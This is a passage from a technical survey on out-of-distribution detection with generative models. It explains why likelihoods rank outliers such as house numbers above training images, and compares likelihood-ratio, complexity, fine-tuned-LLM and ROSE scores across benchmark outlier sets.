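Noisy CIFAR-10 images have an average log-density of at least about −8,900 nats. The noise accounts for 1,536 nats of this, and the rest is the entropy of CIFAR-10, which Glow's result shows is at most 3.464 bits per dimension, or about 7,400 nats. The true density of the noisy data would rank the house number last by about 145,000 nats.

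With noise of this size, the house number could have a density comparable to that of CIFAR-10 images only if some possible CIFAR-10 image came within about 0.024 of it per pixel value, or six of the 256 levels. So "zero density" is a bad premise, but "extremely low density" is a decent replacement, and the estimation-error account is not refuted. A change of coordinates would not easily close so large a gap either, because it would have to squeeze the neighbourhood of the house number, relative to the rest of the space, by a factor of about $10^{20}$ in every pixel value.

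The noise argument does change what has to be checked: we now need to know how close the true distribution comes to house numbers. We can measure the distance from a house number to the nearest training image, but the nearest image that $P$ *could* produce may be closer.

### Cases where the true density is known

A flow's density is exact for the images that the flow itself generates. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST assigns notably lower likelihood to its own samples than to MNIST digits. So at least one distribution produces mostly clothing but has an exact density that is higher on digits, which means that a reversal can occur without estimation error. The result doesn't show that the true Fashion-MNIST distribution has this property, because the flow may have acquired it through estimation error.

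Wang and colleagues used the same method to test how well models recover a known density. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, treated its density as the true one, and trained other models on 80,000 of its samples. They generated outliers by setting half of the autoencoder's random code to zero, which yields images with higher true density. A correct model should therefore rank these outliers *above* the in-distribution images. PixelCNN++ did, and so did an energy-based model, a type that learns an unnormalised score for each image. But the energy-based model's estimates for the two groups overlapped much more than the true values did, because it underestimated the outliers' density relative to that of the in-distribution images.

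In Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the true likelihoods were known, the energy-based model gave outliers too low a likelihood, an error that would make it look like a better detector. Other researchers' reports that energy-based models give outliers low likelihood on the usual benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence that flows and autoregressive models are at fault. Wang and colleagues conclude that 80,000 images in thousands of dimensions provide too little information about density away from the data, and that there is unlikely to be a clear-cut answer to whether real outliers should have high likelihood.

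The opposite experiment would train models on data from a source that provably excludes the outliers, such as a program that draws clothing and can't draw digits. If the models still assigned higher likelihood to digits, estimation error would be the only possible cause. This would be good evidence that estimation error is enough to cause the failure. It would not show that estimation error causes the failure in models trained on CIFAR-10, because we can't inspect the process that produced those images.

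### Do better models reverse less?

Most evidence suggests that the reversal does not fade as models improve, at least when improvement means a better fit to held-out data. If estimation error were the cause, we might expect it to fade.

Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The worst-fitting flows were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell as the likelihood of held-out faces rose. They also fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity. Each step lowered the likelihood on ImageNet and improved detection of unfamiliar object classes. Just and Ghosal's best-fitting flow, with 44 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.50 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, below all their simpler models.

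Better image quality doesn't help either, since diffusion models show the same reversal. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that the highest-density images found for such models were blurry pictures and cartoons, though the training sets contained no cartoons. For a model of faces, images with less information, measured by compressed file size, had higher log density, with a correlation of 97%. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, which failed badly at detecting photographs of textures as outliers but did reasonably well on iNaturalist. It often restored noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on textures.

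A defender of the estimation-error account can explain all this. By the arithmetic above, held-out likelihood barely depends on how the model treats the regions where outliers lie, so a model may improve on that measure and stay just as wrong about house numbers. This reply is fair, but it means that no ordinary measure of model quality can be evidence for or against the account.

Zhang and colleagues use their last experiment to argue that a correct model is within reach. They trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST with an extra term in the objective that lowers the likelihood of MNIST digits, and compared it with ordinary training, using five random seeds for each. The extra term raised the AUROC from 0.097 to 1.000 and lowered the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing only from −1,550 to −1,562, a drop of about 0.02 bits per dimension. They infer that the architecture contains equally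 good solutions without the reversal, and that maximum likelihood with gradient descent fails to find them.

The inference holds, but the result would have looked the same if the true density of Fashion-MNIST were high on digits, because wrongly removing a little probability from a tiny region hurts a model's fit no more than wrongly adding it. The experiment also needed the digits for training, and the flows that Kirichenko and colleagues trained to reject one set of outliers learned little about others.

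### What finite data say about the support

*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) explains why sampling can't establish that two distributions overlap. Finite samples from two continuous distributions almost surely have no point in common, so they can't rule out that the supports are disjoint, and without further assumptions every upper bound on the total variation distance is trivial. Samples can give lower bounds. If the accuracies of Just and Ghosal's small network hold for new images, the distance between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is at least 0.956 − 0.009 = 0.947. But no finite sample can raise such a bound to 1. Zero mistakes on 10,000 images from each set would still be compatible with error rates of up to 0.03%. So data can't confirm the premise of either account.

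The choice between them therefore matters less for building a detector than it first seems. Suppose Zhang and colleagues are right that every relevant outlier falls outside the support of $P$. This is already an assumption about $Q$, and a useful one, because flagging everything outside the support causes no false alarms. But the builder still has to decide where the support ends. The 50,000 training images are compatible with a support that extends barely beyond them and with one that includes every photograph ever taken. If no held-out image lies between a tight boundary and a loose one, both have the same measured false alarm rate, and the only reason to prefer one is a view about which outliers might turn up in the gap.

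The choice of representation raises the same issue. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 0.0005 and each cat breed 0.05. A perfect model of breeds gives horses a probability of zero, but a model that mistakenly gives them 0.001 ranks them above every dog. If a model only distinguishes dogs from cats, it gives each 0.5, and the same mistake still leaves horses ranked below both. The effect of estimation error therefore depends on which differences the model ignores. Ignoring breeds makes horses easier to detect, but it prevents the model from detecting an eleventh breed of cat.

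## Likelihood ratios against a background model

Typicality tests keep a single model and change how they read its likelihood. The other main response adds a second model, the background model, and scores an input by how much better the first model predicts it than the second:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{bg}}(x).$$

The test flags an input as an outlier when the ratio of its likelihood under $p_\theta$ to its likelihood under the background model is low. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if $p_\theta$ is the true density of the in-distribution $P$ and the background model is the true density of the outlier distribution $Q$, no test detects more outliers at the same false-positive rate. $Q$ is unknown, so researchers have used very different substitutes, including a model trained on noisy copies of the training data and an image file compressor. Most of them were trying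 to cancel something that inflates likelihoods rather than to estimate $Q$.

### Background and semantics

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed the method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* while working on identifying bacteria from DNA fragments, which often come from species that nobody has catalogued. They trained a recurrent network on ten known genera to predict each letter of a 250-letter fragment from the letters before it, then tested it on 60 genera that biologists discovered in 2016 or later.

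The network's likelihood barely separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and is often similar in related genera. Similarly, for a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, an image's log-likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and MNIST digits are mostly black.

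Ren and colleagues therefore assume that each position in an input belongs either to a background part $x_B$, which follows general statistics such as letter frequencies, or to a semantic part $x_S$, which carries the patterns specific to the training data. They also assume that the two parts are independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. Nobody observes which positions belong to which part. The method gets around this by training a second model with the same architecture on randomly altered copies of the training data. The alterations should destroy the specific patterns and leave the general statistics roughly intact. The score then splits into two terms:

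$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{bg}}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\text{bg}}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\text{bg}}(x_S)}.$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the background term is zero and only the semantic term remains. That term should be large for in-distribution inputs because only the first model has learned their semantic patterns.

An example with invented numbers shows how this reverses a ranking. Suppose both models assign 0.2 bits to each black pixel. The main model assigns 4 bits to each garment pixel and the background model assigns 6, while both assign 6 to each pixel in a digit's strokes. Under the main model, a picture of a coat with 400 black pixels and 384 garment pixels takes 1,616 bits, and a digit with 640 black pixels and 144 stroke pixels takes 992, so the digit has the higher likelihood. But the coat's score is 384 × 2 = 768 bits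 and the digit's is 0. Ren and colleagues saw roughly this pattern, with the scores of MNIST digits clustered around 0 and those of Fashion-MNIST images mostly positive.

Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions, since the black pixels around a coat trace its outline. An autoregressive model doesn't need it, because its log-likelihood is already a sum with one term per position, and we can sort those terms into background and semantic ones without assuming anything about how the parts arose. The background terms must still be equal under the two models, which is hard to check because the split is unobserved. The best evidence is indirect and comes from plots by Ren and colleagues of each pixel's contribution, in which black pixels contributed most to the likelihood and the pixels of the garment or digit contributed most to the ratio.

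### Choosing the mutation rate

To make the altered copies, Ren and colleagues select each position with probability $\mu$ and replace its value with a random one. (Their text excludes the original value from the draw and their pseudocode includes it. This hardly matters for 256 pixel levels, but with four DNA letters a quarter of the draws would change nothing.)

Someone has to choose the rate $\mu$. At $\mu = 0$, the two models learn the same distribution, and the ratio is useless. At $\mu = 1$, the copies are pure noise, so the background model becomes uniform and the method reduces to density thresholding. A useful rate lies in between, and in-distribution data alone don't identify it.

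Ren and colleagues chose the mutation rate for the background model's training data using outliers other than those in the test. They used NotMNIST letters for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, CIFAR-10 images converted to grey for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 for bacteria. The best rates were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. They tuned the strength of a penalty on large network weights in the same way.

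| In-distribution and outliers | Likelihood | Ratio, $\mu$ tuned | Ratio, $\mu$ and weight penalty tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria, later genera | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

These are AUROCs averaged over ten training runs. The paper's headline figure for the first pair, a rise from 0.091 to 0.996, comes from a single run. On the bacteria, the ratio did better than every other method in the comparison, including an ensemble of 20 classifiers (0.695), but it still ranks an inlier and an outlier incorrectly about one time in four. The image results are also somewhat fragile, since rescaling the pixel values before they enter the network lowered the AUROC on the first pair to 0.936.

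The method was not tuned on the test outliers, but it was tuned on similar ones. NotMNIST letters are small grey characters, much like MNIST digits, and bacteria discovered from 2011 to 2016 resemble later discoveries. When no outliers are available for tuning, Ren and colleagues propose making some by mutating 2% of the pixels in training images. On Fashion-MNIST, tuning on these images selected a mutation rate of 0.1 for the background model instead of 0.3, and still gave an AUROC of 0.958 against MNIST. The same background model had an AUROC of 0.989 on the mutated images but only 0.414 on NotMNIST, so the good result on MNIST was partly luck.

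### A compressor as the denominator

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, attribute the reversal to image complexity. They scored twelve image sets with models trained on CIFAR-10 and found that likelihood fell as the images became more complex. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest. In a controlled test, they simplified the noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, and its likelihood under Glow rose at every step.

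They measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression with PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF, which gives an upper bound on the length of its shortest possible description. Across all the image sets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. The image sets include constant images and pure noise, which widen the range and make the correlations look stronger than they would be among ordinary photographs. Still, on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, PNG size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077, close to the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood, so training a network with millions of parameters added almost nothing for this task.

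Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's cost, both in bits per dimension, and flags high values:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(x)}{d} - L(x).$$

This is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background model. A lossless compressor corresponds to a probability distribution in which an image that needs $n$ bits has probability proportional to $2^{-n}$. Feeding random bits to the decompressor would draw samples from that distribution. The implied outliers are therefore images that the format stores in few bits, such as blank and smooth ones, and house numbers are much closer to these images than static is.

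With FLIF and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 against SVHN, from 0.621 to 0.863 against CelebA faces, and from 0.609 to 0.931 against traffic signs. With PixelCNN++, the score did less well on photographs. Its AUROC was only 0.535 on CIFAR-100, and on a small version of ImageNet it did worse than the plain likelihood.

These numbers slightly overstate detection performance because Serrà and colleagues computed the in-distribution scores on training images, which a model tends to fit better than new ones. When they treated CIFAR-10 test images as outliers, the Glow score separated them from the training images with an AUROC of 0.618, although both sets come from the same source and the AUROC should be 0.5.

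### Photographs in general

If a compressor can serve as a model of images in general, a model trained on many images should work better. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister et al. (2020) trained a Glow model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small, varied photographs. They then fine-tuned a copy on CIFAR-10 and used the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods as the score.

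Their reason was that networks trained on different image sets assign nearly the same likelihoods. Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.96 for every pair of models. The shared ranking mostly reflects local texture. A crude score based on how much each pixel differs from the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood.

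Another experiment combined the strengths of the spatial frequencies in one image with their positions (phases) from another. The result looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths and below 0.05 with that of the other image. Glow's likelihood therefore depends very little on what a picture shows.

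When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones, detection again improved while the fit worsened. The AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, and the negative log-likelihood rose from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension.

Subtracting the Tiny Images model's log-likelihood removes the shared part. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.088 to 0.939 against SVHN, from 0.693 to 0.892 against LSUN scenes and from 0.517 to 0.668 against CIFAR-100. The implied outliers are photographs of anything. These include the CIFAR-10 classes, since aeroplanes and cats are common subjects, but this is harmless in theory. If the general distribution is a mixture of $P$ and some $Q$, the ratio of $P$ to the mixture ranks inputs exactly as $p(x)/q(x)$ does, by the identity that Blanchard, Lee and Scott use for unlabelled data.

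Schirrmeister and colleagues also tried medical images. They trained on one type of brain scan and treated three other types as outliers. The likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.533, the ratio to the Tiny Images model 0.683, and the ratio to a model of all four types 0.783. The four-type model comes closest to the true $Q$ because its training set included the outlier types, so 0.683 is the more relevant figure for a hospital expecting an unfamiliar type of scan.

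One can also train the in-distribution model to lower its likelihood on Tiny Images, using the log-likelihood ratio as the output of a classifier that separates in-distribution images from Tiny Images. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.668 to 0.845. A simpler method needs no second model and uses only the likelihood contribution of the last of Glow's three stages, which holds most of the information about the object. Its AUROC was 0.929 against SVHN but only 0.600 against CIFAR-100.

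### Local texture

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, build a background model without extra data or altered copies. They train two autoregressive models on the same images. The full model predicts each pixel from all the earlier ones, while the local model uses only earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. Samples from the local model have plausible texture but show nothing recognisable.

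| Images scored | Full model (bits per dimension) | Local model | Advantage of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |

The full model and the local model were both trained on CIFAR-10. The full model, which sees the whole image, encodes a CIFAR-10 photograph in about 400 fewer bits than the local model but has no advantage on an SVHN house number. The long-range structure it learned was specific to CIFAR-10, while the local patterns carried over to the other datasets. Using this advantage, $\log p_{\text{full}}(x) - \log p_{\text{local}}(x)$, as the score gave an AUROC of 0.969 against SVHN and 0.949 against CelebA, compared with 0.113 and 0.602 for the full model's likelihood.

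Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh interpret the score as the density of a "non-local" model. They assume that the full density is the product of a local and a non-local factor, divided by a constant. This is a weak assumption, because for almost any two densities one can define the second factor as their ratio. Their substantive claim is that this ratio captures what an image depicts, and the evidence for it is the detection result. The ratio also depends on the width of the local model's window, because as the window grows, the local model turns into the full one and the ratio becomes constant.

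The local model compresses unfamiliar images very well. Trained only on CIFAR-10, it needs 2.13 bits per dimension for SVHN, whereas FLIF needs 2.93. This also casts doubt on one of the decision rules that Serrà and colleagues suggest, which flags an input whenever the compressor encodes it in fewer bits than the model does. On average, the full model beats FLIF by 0.80 bits per dimension on SVHN and by 1.07 on CIFAR-10 (where FLIF needs 4.19), so the rule would accept a typical house number. Only the size of the gap separates the two sets, and a threshold for it still has to come from in-distribution data.

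The four kinds of denominator correspond to quite different outliers but reach similar AUROCs on the standard pairs:

| Denominator | Outliers it stands for | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (plain likelihood) | Static | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Model of mutated copies (Ren and colleagues) | Training images with random pixels | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| FLIF with Glow (Serrà and colleagues) | Images that compress well | 0.998 | 0.950 |
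| Tiny Images model (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | Photographs of anything | not tested | 0.939 |
| Local model (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh) | Familiar texture without objects | 1.000 | 0.969 |

The networks and evaluation sets differ between rows, so the small differences mean little.

### A language model before and after fine-tuning

Many organisations fine-tune a large language model, which means taking one trained on general text and training it further on their own documents. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the fine-tuned model as the numerator of the likelihood ratio and the original, or base, model as the denominator. An input counts as an outlier if fine-tuning barely improved its likelihood or reduced it. For example, a model fine-tuned on legal documents should predict a new contract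 much better than its base model does, but should predict a recipe no better.

The implied outliers are texts on any subject in ordinary language. This is a stronger assumption than assuming a uniform distribution, under which text looks like random typing, and it is useful when the actual outliers are ordinary texts.

In one test they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on messages from online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups) and used short sentences from film reviews as outliers. The likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008, an even more extreme reversal than with house numbers. This is mostly because the newsgroup messages are much longer than the review sentences. Each additional word multiplies the likelihood by a probability below 1, so shorter texts tend to score higher regardless of topic. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

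The outliers can also be similar to the training data, such as requests to a virtual assistant that fall outside the categories it handles. On three sets of such requests, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.994, from 0.912 to 0.993 and from 0.821 to 0.917. On the last set, which has 150 in-distribution categories, a method that uses the category labels reached an AUROC of 0.982.

Spam filtering shows what happens when the outliers don't fit the assumption. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on legitimate messages only.

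| Spam collection | Likelihood | Ratio to the base model | Ratio to a model fine-tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin e-mails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, and the SpamAssassin e-mails include long technical headers. Neither looks like ordinary language, so the base model approximates their distribution poorly, and the plain likelihood detects spam better than the ratio does. When the denominator is trained on spam instead, the ratio is almost perfect on all three collections.

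Short inputs are another difficulty. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, using general-knowledge questions as outliers. The ratio computed on the question alone was worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.13 on two sets of questions. Computing it on the fine-tuned model's answer instead raised these to 0.64 and 0.61. Off-topic questions tend to produce odd answers. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model worked out the percentage of states that have them and gave 30 as its final answer. With a model fine-tuned on law, the ratio on the answer reached 0.91 and 0.89 on general-knowledge questions.

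Ganguly and colleagues, whose guardrail uses text embeddings, object that the ratio requires running two large models and assumes that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. The spam results support the second objection. The first matters less to organisations that already have both models, though they still have to run the second one on every input.

### What cancels in a ratio

A ratio does not depend on the coordinates that describe the inputs. By the change-of-variables formula, an invertible map $f$ divides every density at $x$ by the same factor, the amount by which $f$ stretches volume there. Therefore

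$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(f(x))}{q_{\text{new}}(f(x))} = \frac{p(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}}{q(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose the three inspectors who disagreed about which holes to flag in the drilled plate now agree that a faulty machine picks each hole's distance from the centre uniformly at random.

| Recorded value | Density of normal holes | Density of faulty holes | Ratio |
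|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | $1$ | $2x$ |
| $x^2$ | $1$ | $1/(2x)$ | $2x$ |
| $x^4$ | $1/(2x^2)$ | $1/(4x^3)$ | $2x$ |

All three now flag holes near the centre, and each has a cutoff of 0.2 at a 4% false alarm rate. Naming one physical fault produces this agreement, which is why Le Lan and Dinh insist on stating the assumption explicitly.

The likelihood ratio between two fixed distributions doesn't depend on how the inputs are represented, but a denominator rebuilt after each conversion can change unnoticed. For example, converting images from stored pixel values to light intensities changes the relative sizes of their PNG files, so the compressor then represents a different distribution. Likewise, the effect of replacing a pixel with a random level depends on how the levels are spaced.

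The entropy of the outliers also cancels, at least on the surface. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that averaging the log ratio over samples from $Q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\right] = D(Q\|R) - D(Q\|P),$$

where $R$ is the background distribution and $r$ its density. The term $H(Q)$, which raised the likelihood of house numbers, appears in both log-likelihoods and drops out. They offer this as an explanation for the success of ratio methods.

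The cancellation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Samples from $P$ have an average log ratio of $D(P\|R)$ if the model of $P$ is exact, so outliers score higher on average exactly when

$$D(Q\|R) > D(Q\|P) + D(P\|R).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence can satisfy this condition because, unlike an ordinary distance, it doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality. If $R$ is uniform, the condition becomes the earlier one on entropies, $H(Q) + D(Q\|P) < H(P)$. If $R$ equals $Q$, the left side is zero and the average ranking can't be reversed. For choices of $R$ in between, the average ranking isn't reversed if $R$ describes the outliers well enough, so choosing a background distribution still depends on what the outliers look like.

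### A principled test or a patch?

Zhang and Wischik think density thresholding is a special case of the likelihood ratio, and that the literature has this relation backwards. In their account, every method in this section compares $P$ with an explicit stand-in for $Q$, which they call an OOD proxy, and density thresholding uses a constant proxy. Thresholding is therefore a test for static, so the high likelihood of house numbers is not a malfunction. They conclude that the likelihood ratio "is not a hack to fix density-based detection".

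They also propose dropping the informal notion of semantics, which is hard to define rigorously, and instead define the semantic features of $P$ as those the proxy lacks. Under this definition, which features count as background depends on the denominator. Local texture is background when the denominator is the local model, and everything common to ordinary prose is background when it is a base language model.

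Ren and colleagues and Serrà and colleagues describe their own work differently, as correcting a defect in the likelihoods that generative models assign. Ren and colleagues argue that background statistics confound the likelihood and that the ratio corrects for them, while Serrà and colleagues argue that complexity biases the likelihood and that the compressed size compensates for it. Serrà and colleagues note that their score has the form of a likelihood ratio, but they treat the compressor as a universal model of all inputs rather than as a guess about outliers.

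Both accounts describe something real, which becomes clear if one separates the estimates from the truth. Write each model's log density as the true value plus an error, $e_p(x)$ for the main model and $e_r(x)$ for the background model. The score is then

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)} + \big(e_p(x) - e_r(x)\big).$$

Zhang and Wischik's argument concerns the true ratio. Correcting a defect means making the two errors cancel.

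The true likelihood ratio matters even when there are no model errors to cancel. For example, the likelihood under a perfect model of $P$ is nearly useless by itself for detecting the narrow Gaussian outliers from the first section.

The ratio also depends on the two models' errors. Schirrmeister and colleagues paired a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images, and the AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.939 to 0.166. This happened even though PixelCNN++ fits images better than Glow and so should estimate the denominator better. Its advantage over Glow is much larger on CIFAR-10 images than on house numbers, so subtracting its log-likelihood lowers the scores of the in-distribution images more. Two models with the same architecture make similar errors, which mostly cancel.

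The success of Ren and colleagues' method is also hard to explain by its proxy alone. The proxy represents pictures of clothing with random pixels, which look nothing like handwritten digits. By Bitterwolf and colleagues' result, an ideal classifier trained to separate training images from mutated copies would rank inputs as the exact ratio does. Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier, and its AUROC on MNIST was 0.455, against 0.994 for the pair of generative models. The comparison isn't clean, because they tuned the classifier's mutation rate separately and over lower values. Still, the most likely explanation for the gap is that both generative models assign too much likelihood to black pixels in the same way, and that the subtraction removes this error.

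A builder who accepts the repair account will choose a background model that makes the same mistakes as the main one, and may expect the repaired score to work against outliers in general. One who accepts the proxy account will choose a background model that resembles the expected outliers, and will expect trouble with any others. That trouble appears when SVHN is the training set and CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers. Plain likelihood already works on this pair, and subtracting the PNG size lowered the AUROC of Schirrmeister and colleagues' Glow from 0.983 to 0.744. CIFAR-10 photographs compress badly, whereas PNG stands for outliers that compress well.

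The proxy account also suggests estimating the ratio directly, which avoids relying on the errors of two separate models to cancel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) does this with a classifier that separates the training data from a base distribution, and reports results competitive with those of pairs of generative models. It leaves the choice of base distribution to future work. Zhang and Wischik also leave open which proxies help against many kinds of outliers at once. They suspect that varied real photographs work better as proxies than altered training images because the photographs are more similar to the test outliers or partly overlap with them.

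## How results depend on the outliers chosen

If every score amounts to a test against some implied outlier distribution, each detector should do well on outliers that resemble its implied distribution and badly on others. Published comparisons make it possible to check this, because researchers usually run several detectors on the same trained model and the same outlier sets.

### One model and nine sets of outliers

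In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, Cai and Li (2022) trained a variational autoencoder on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on nine sets of outliers. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood, of the ratio between that likelihood and the likelihood under a background model trained on altered copies of the training images, and of the complexity score, which subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood. KMNIST contains Japanese characters, and Omniglot contains characters from many alphabets.

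| Outliers | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| KMNIST | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| NotMNIST | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.909 |
| Omniglot | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.905 |
| LSUN | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |
| Constant images | 0.938 | 0.416 | 1.000 |
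| Average | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.819 |

Each score fails on some outliers. The complexity score corrects the reversal on MNIST but is no better than chance on noise, which the plain likelihood detects perfectly. This fits the compressor's role as an implicit model of outliers, which gives high probability to inputs that compress well. Noise compresses badly, so subtracting its large compressed size cancels its high negative log-likelihood.

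The choice of compressor matters as much as the choice of method. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the complexity score on a very similar model with two compressors. The AUROC was 0.934 on MNIST and 0.443 on noise with PNG, but 0.449 on MNIST and 1.000 on noise with JPEG2000.

Cai and Li's own method gives the model an extra input channel containing the image's fine detail (a greyscale copy minus its blurred version), so that the model has to learn outlines as well as backgrounds. Their score also subtracts the image's compressed size. On Fashion-MNIST, its AUROC averaged 0.976 and never fell below 0.887. But when the training set was CIFAR-10 and the outliers were LSUN scenes, its AUROC was 0.449 with a variational autoencoder and 0.114 with Glow, while the plain likelihood reached 0.926 and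 0.890.

Likelihood regret, another score in the comparison, re-optimises part of the autoencoder for each test image and measures how much the likelihood improves. The better of its two versions had the highest average on Fashion-MNIST, 0.994, but it averaged 0.877 on high-resolution CelebA faces, below the plain likelihood's 0.952.

Even naming the outlier dataset does not fully specify the outliers. Cai and Li, like Choi and colleagues, trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the two papers' AUROCs differ by at most 0.003 for both the likelihood and the complexity score. On LSUN, Cai and Li report AUROCs of 0.926 for the likelihood and 0.174 for the complexity score, while Choi and colleagues report 0.595 and 0.660. The most likely cause of the difference on LSUN is how they prepared the images. Choi and colleagues shrank the shorter side of each image to 32 pixels and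 cropped the excess, while Cai and Li resized all images to 32 × 32.

### The same pictures, darker and brighter

Choi and colleagues also tested how much the likelihood ratio depends on how the background model's training images are altered. They tried random pixel replacement, as Ren and colleagues had done, and three kinds of blurring: applying a Gaussian filter, removing weak frequencies, and removing the small singular values of each colour channel, treated as a matrix. They trained on CIFAR-10 and varied the brightness of the outliers from 0.2 to 1.8 times the original.

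| Alteration | SVHN, 0.2× | SVHN, 1× | SVHN, 1.8× | CelebA, 0.2× | CelebA, 1× | CelebA, 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.870 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.312 | 0.941 | 0.458 | 0.004 |
| Weak frequencies removed | 0.653 | 0.938 | 0.886 | 0.822 | 0.373 | 0.371 |
| Small singular values removed | 0.296 | 0.913 | 0.749 | 0.575 | 0.324 | 0.524 |

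On house numbers at normal brightness, all three kinds of blurring work and random pixels fail almost completely. On faces at normal brightness, all four methods do worse than chance. Gaussian blurring detects dark faces well, while random pixels rank nearly all of them the wrong way round. For bright faces, these two results are reversed. Changing the brightness of a face doesn't change what the picture shows, so the ratio depends on something else.

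The AUROC of 0.050 for random pixels came from a variational autoencoder, whereas the 0.930 that Ren and colleagues reported on the same pair came from PixelCNN++. Cai and Li, who obtained the 0.050, also ran the method on two other types of model and found 0.949 with PixelCNN++ and 0.161 with Glow. An assumption about outliers that suits one model may therefore not carry over to another.

Choi and colleagues had to choose a strength for each alteration. For random pixels, they replaced 20% of the pixels rather than 30% because 20% worked better on MNIST, which is one of their outlier sets.

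They conclude that detectors should not rely on artificial outliers, and propose a score called ROSE that needs none. It estimates how much the model's parameters would have to change if the test input joined the training data. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x)$ with respect to the parameters of one layer, and $F$ is the average of $g g^\top$ over in-distribution data, the score for that layer is

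$$g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x),$$

and high values count as suspicious. ROSE was much steadier in the brightness test, with AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.976 on faces and between 0.807 and 0.965 on house numbers.

ROSE still assumes that outliers would change the model a lot, but some don't. Its AUROC on LSUN was 0.526. With a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, it scored 0.562 on MNIST and 0.518 on KMNIST, compared with 0.850 and 0.930 for the likelihood ratio. Computing ROSE from all of Glow's convolutional layers instead of just one type raised its AUROC on MNIST to 0.733 but lowered it on constant images from 0.996 to 0.852.

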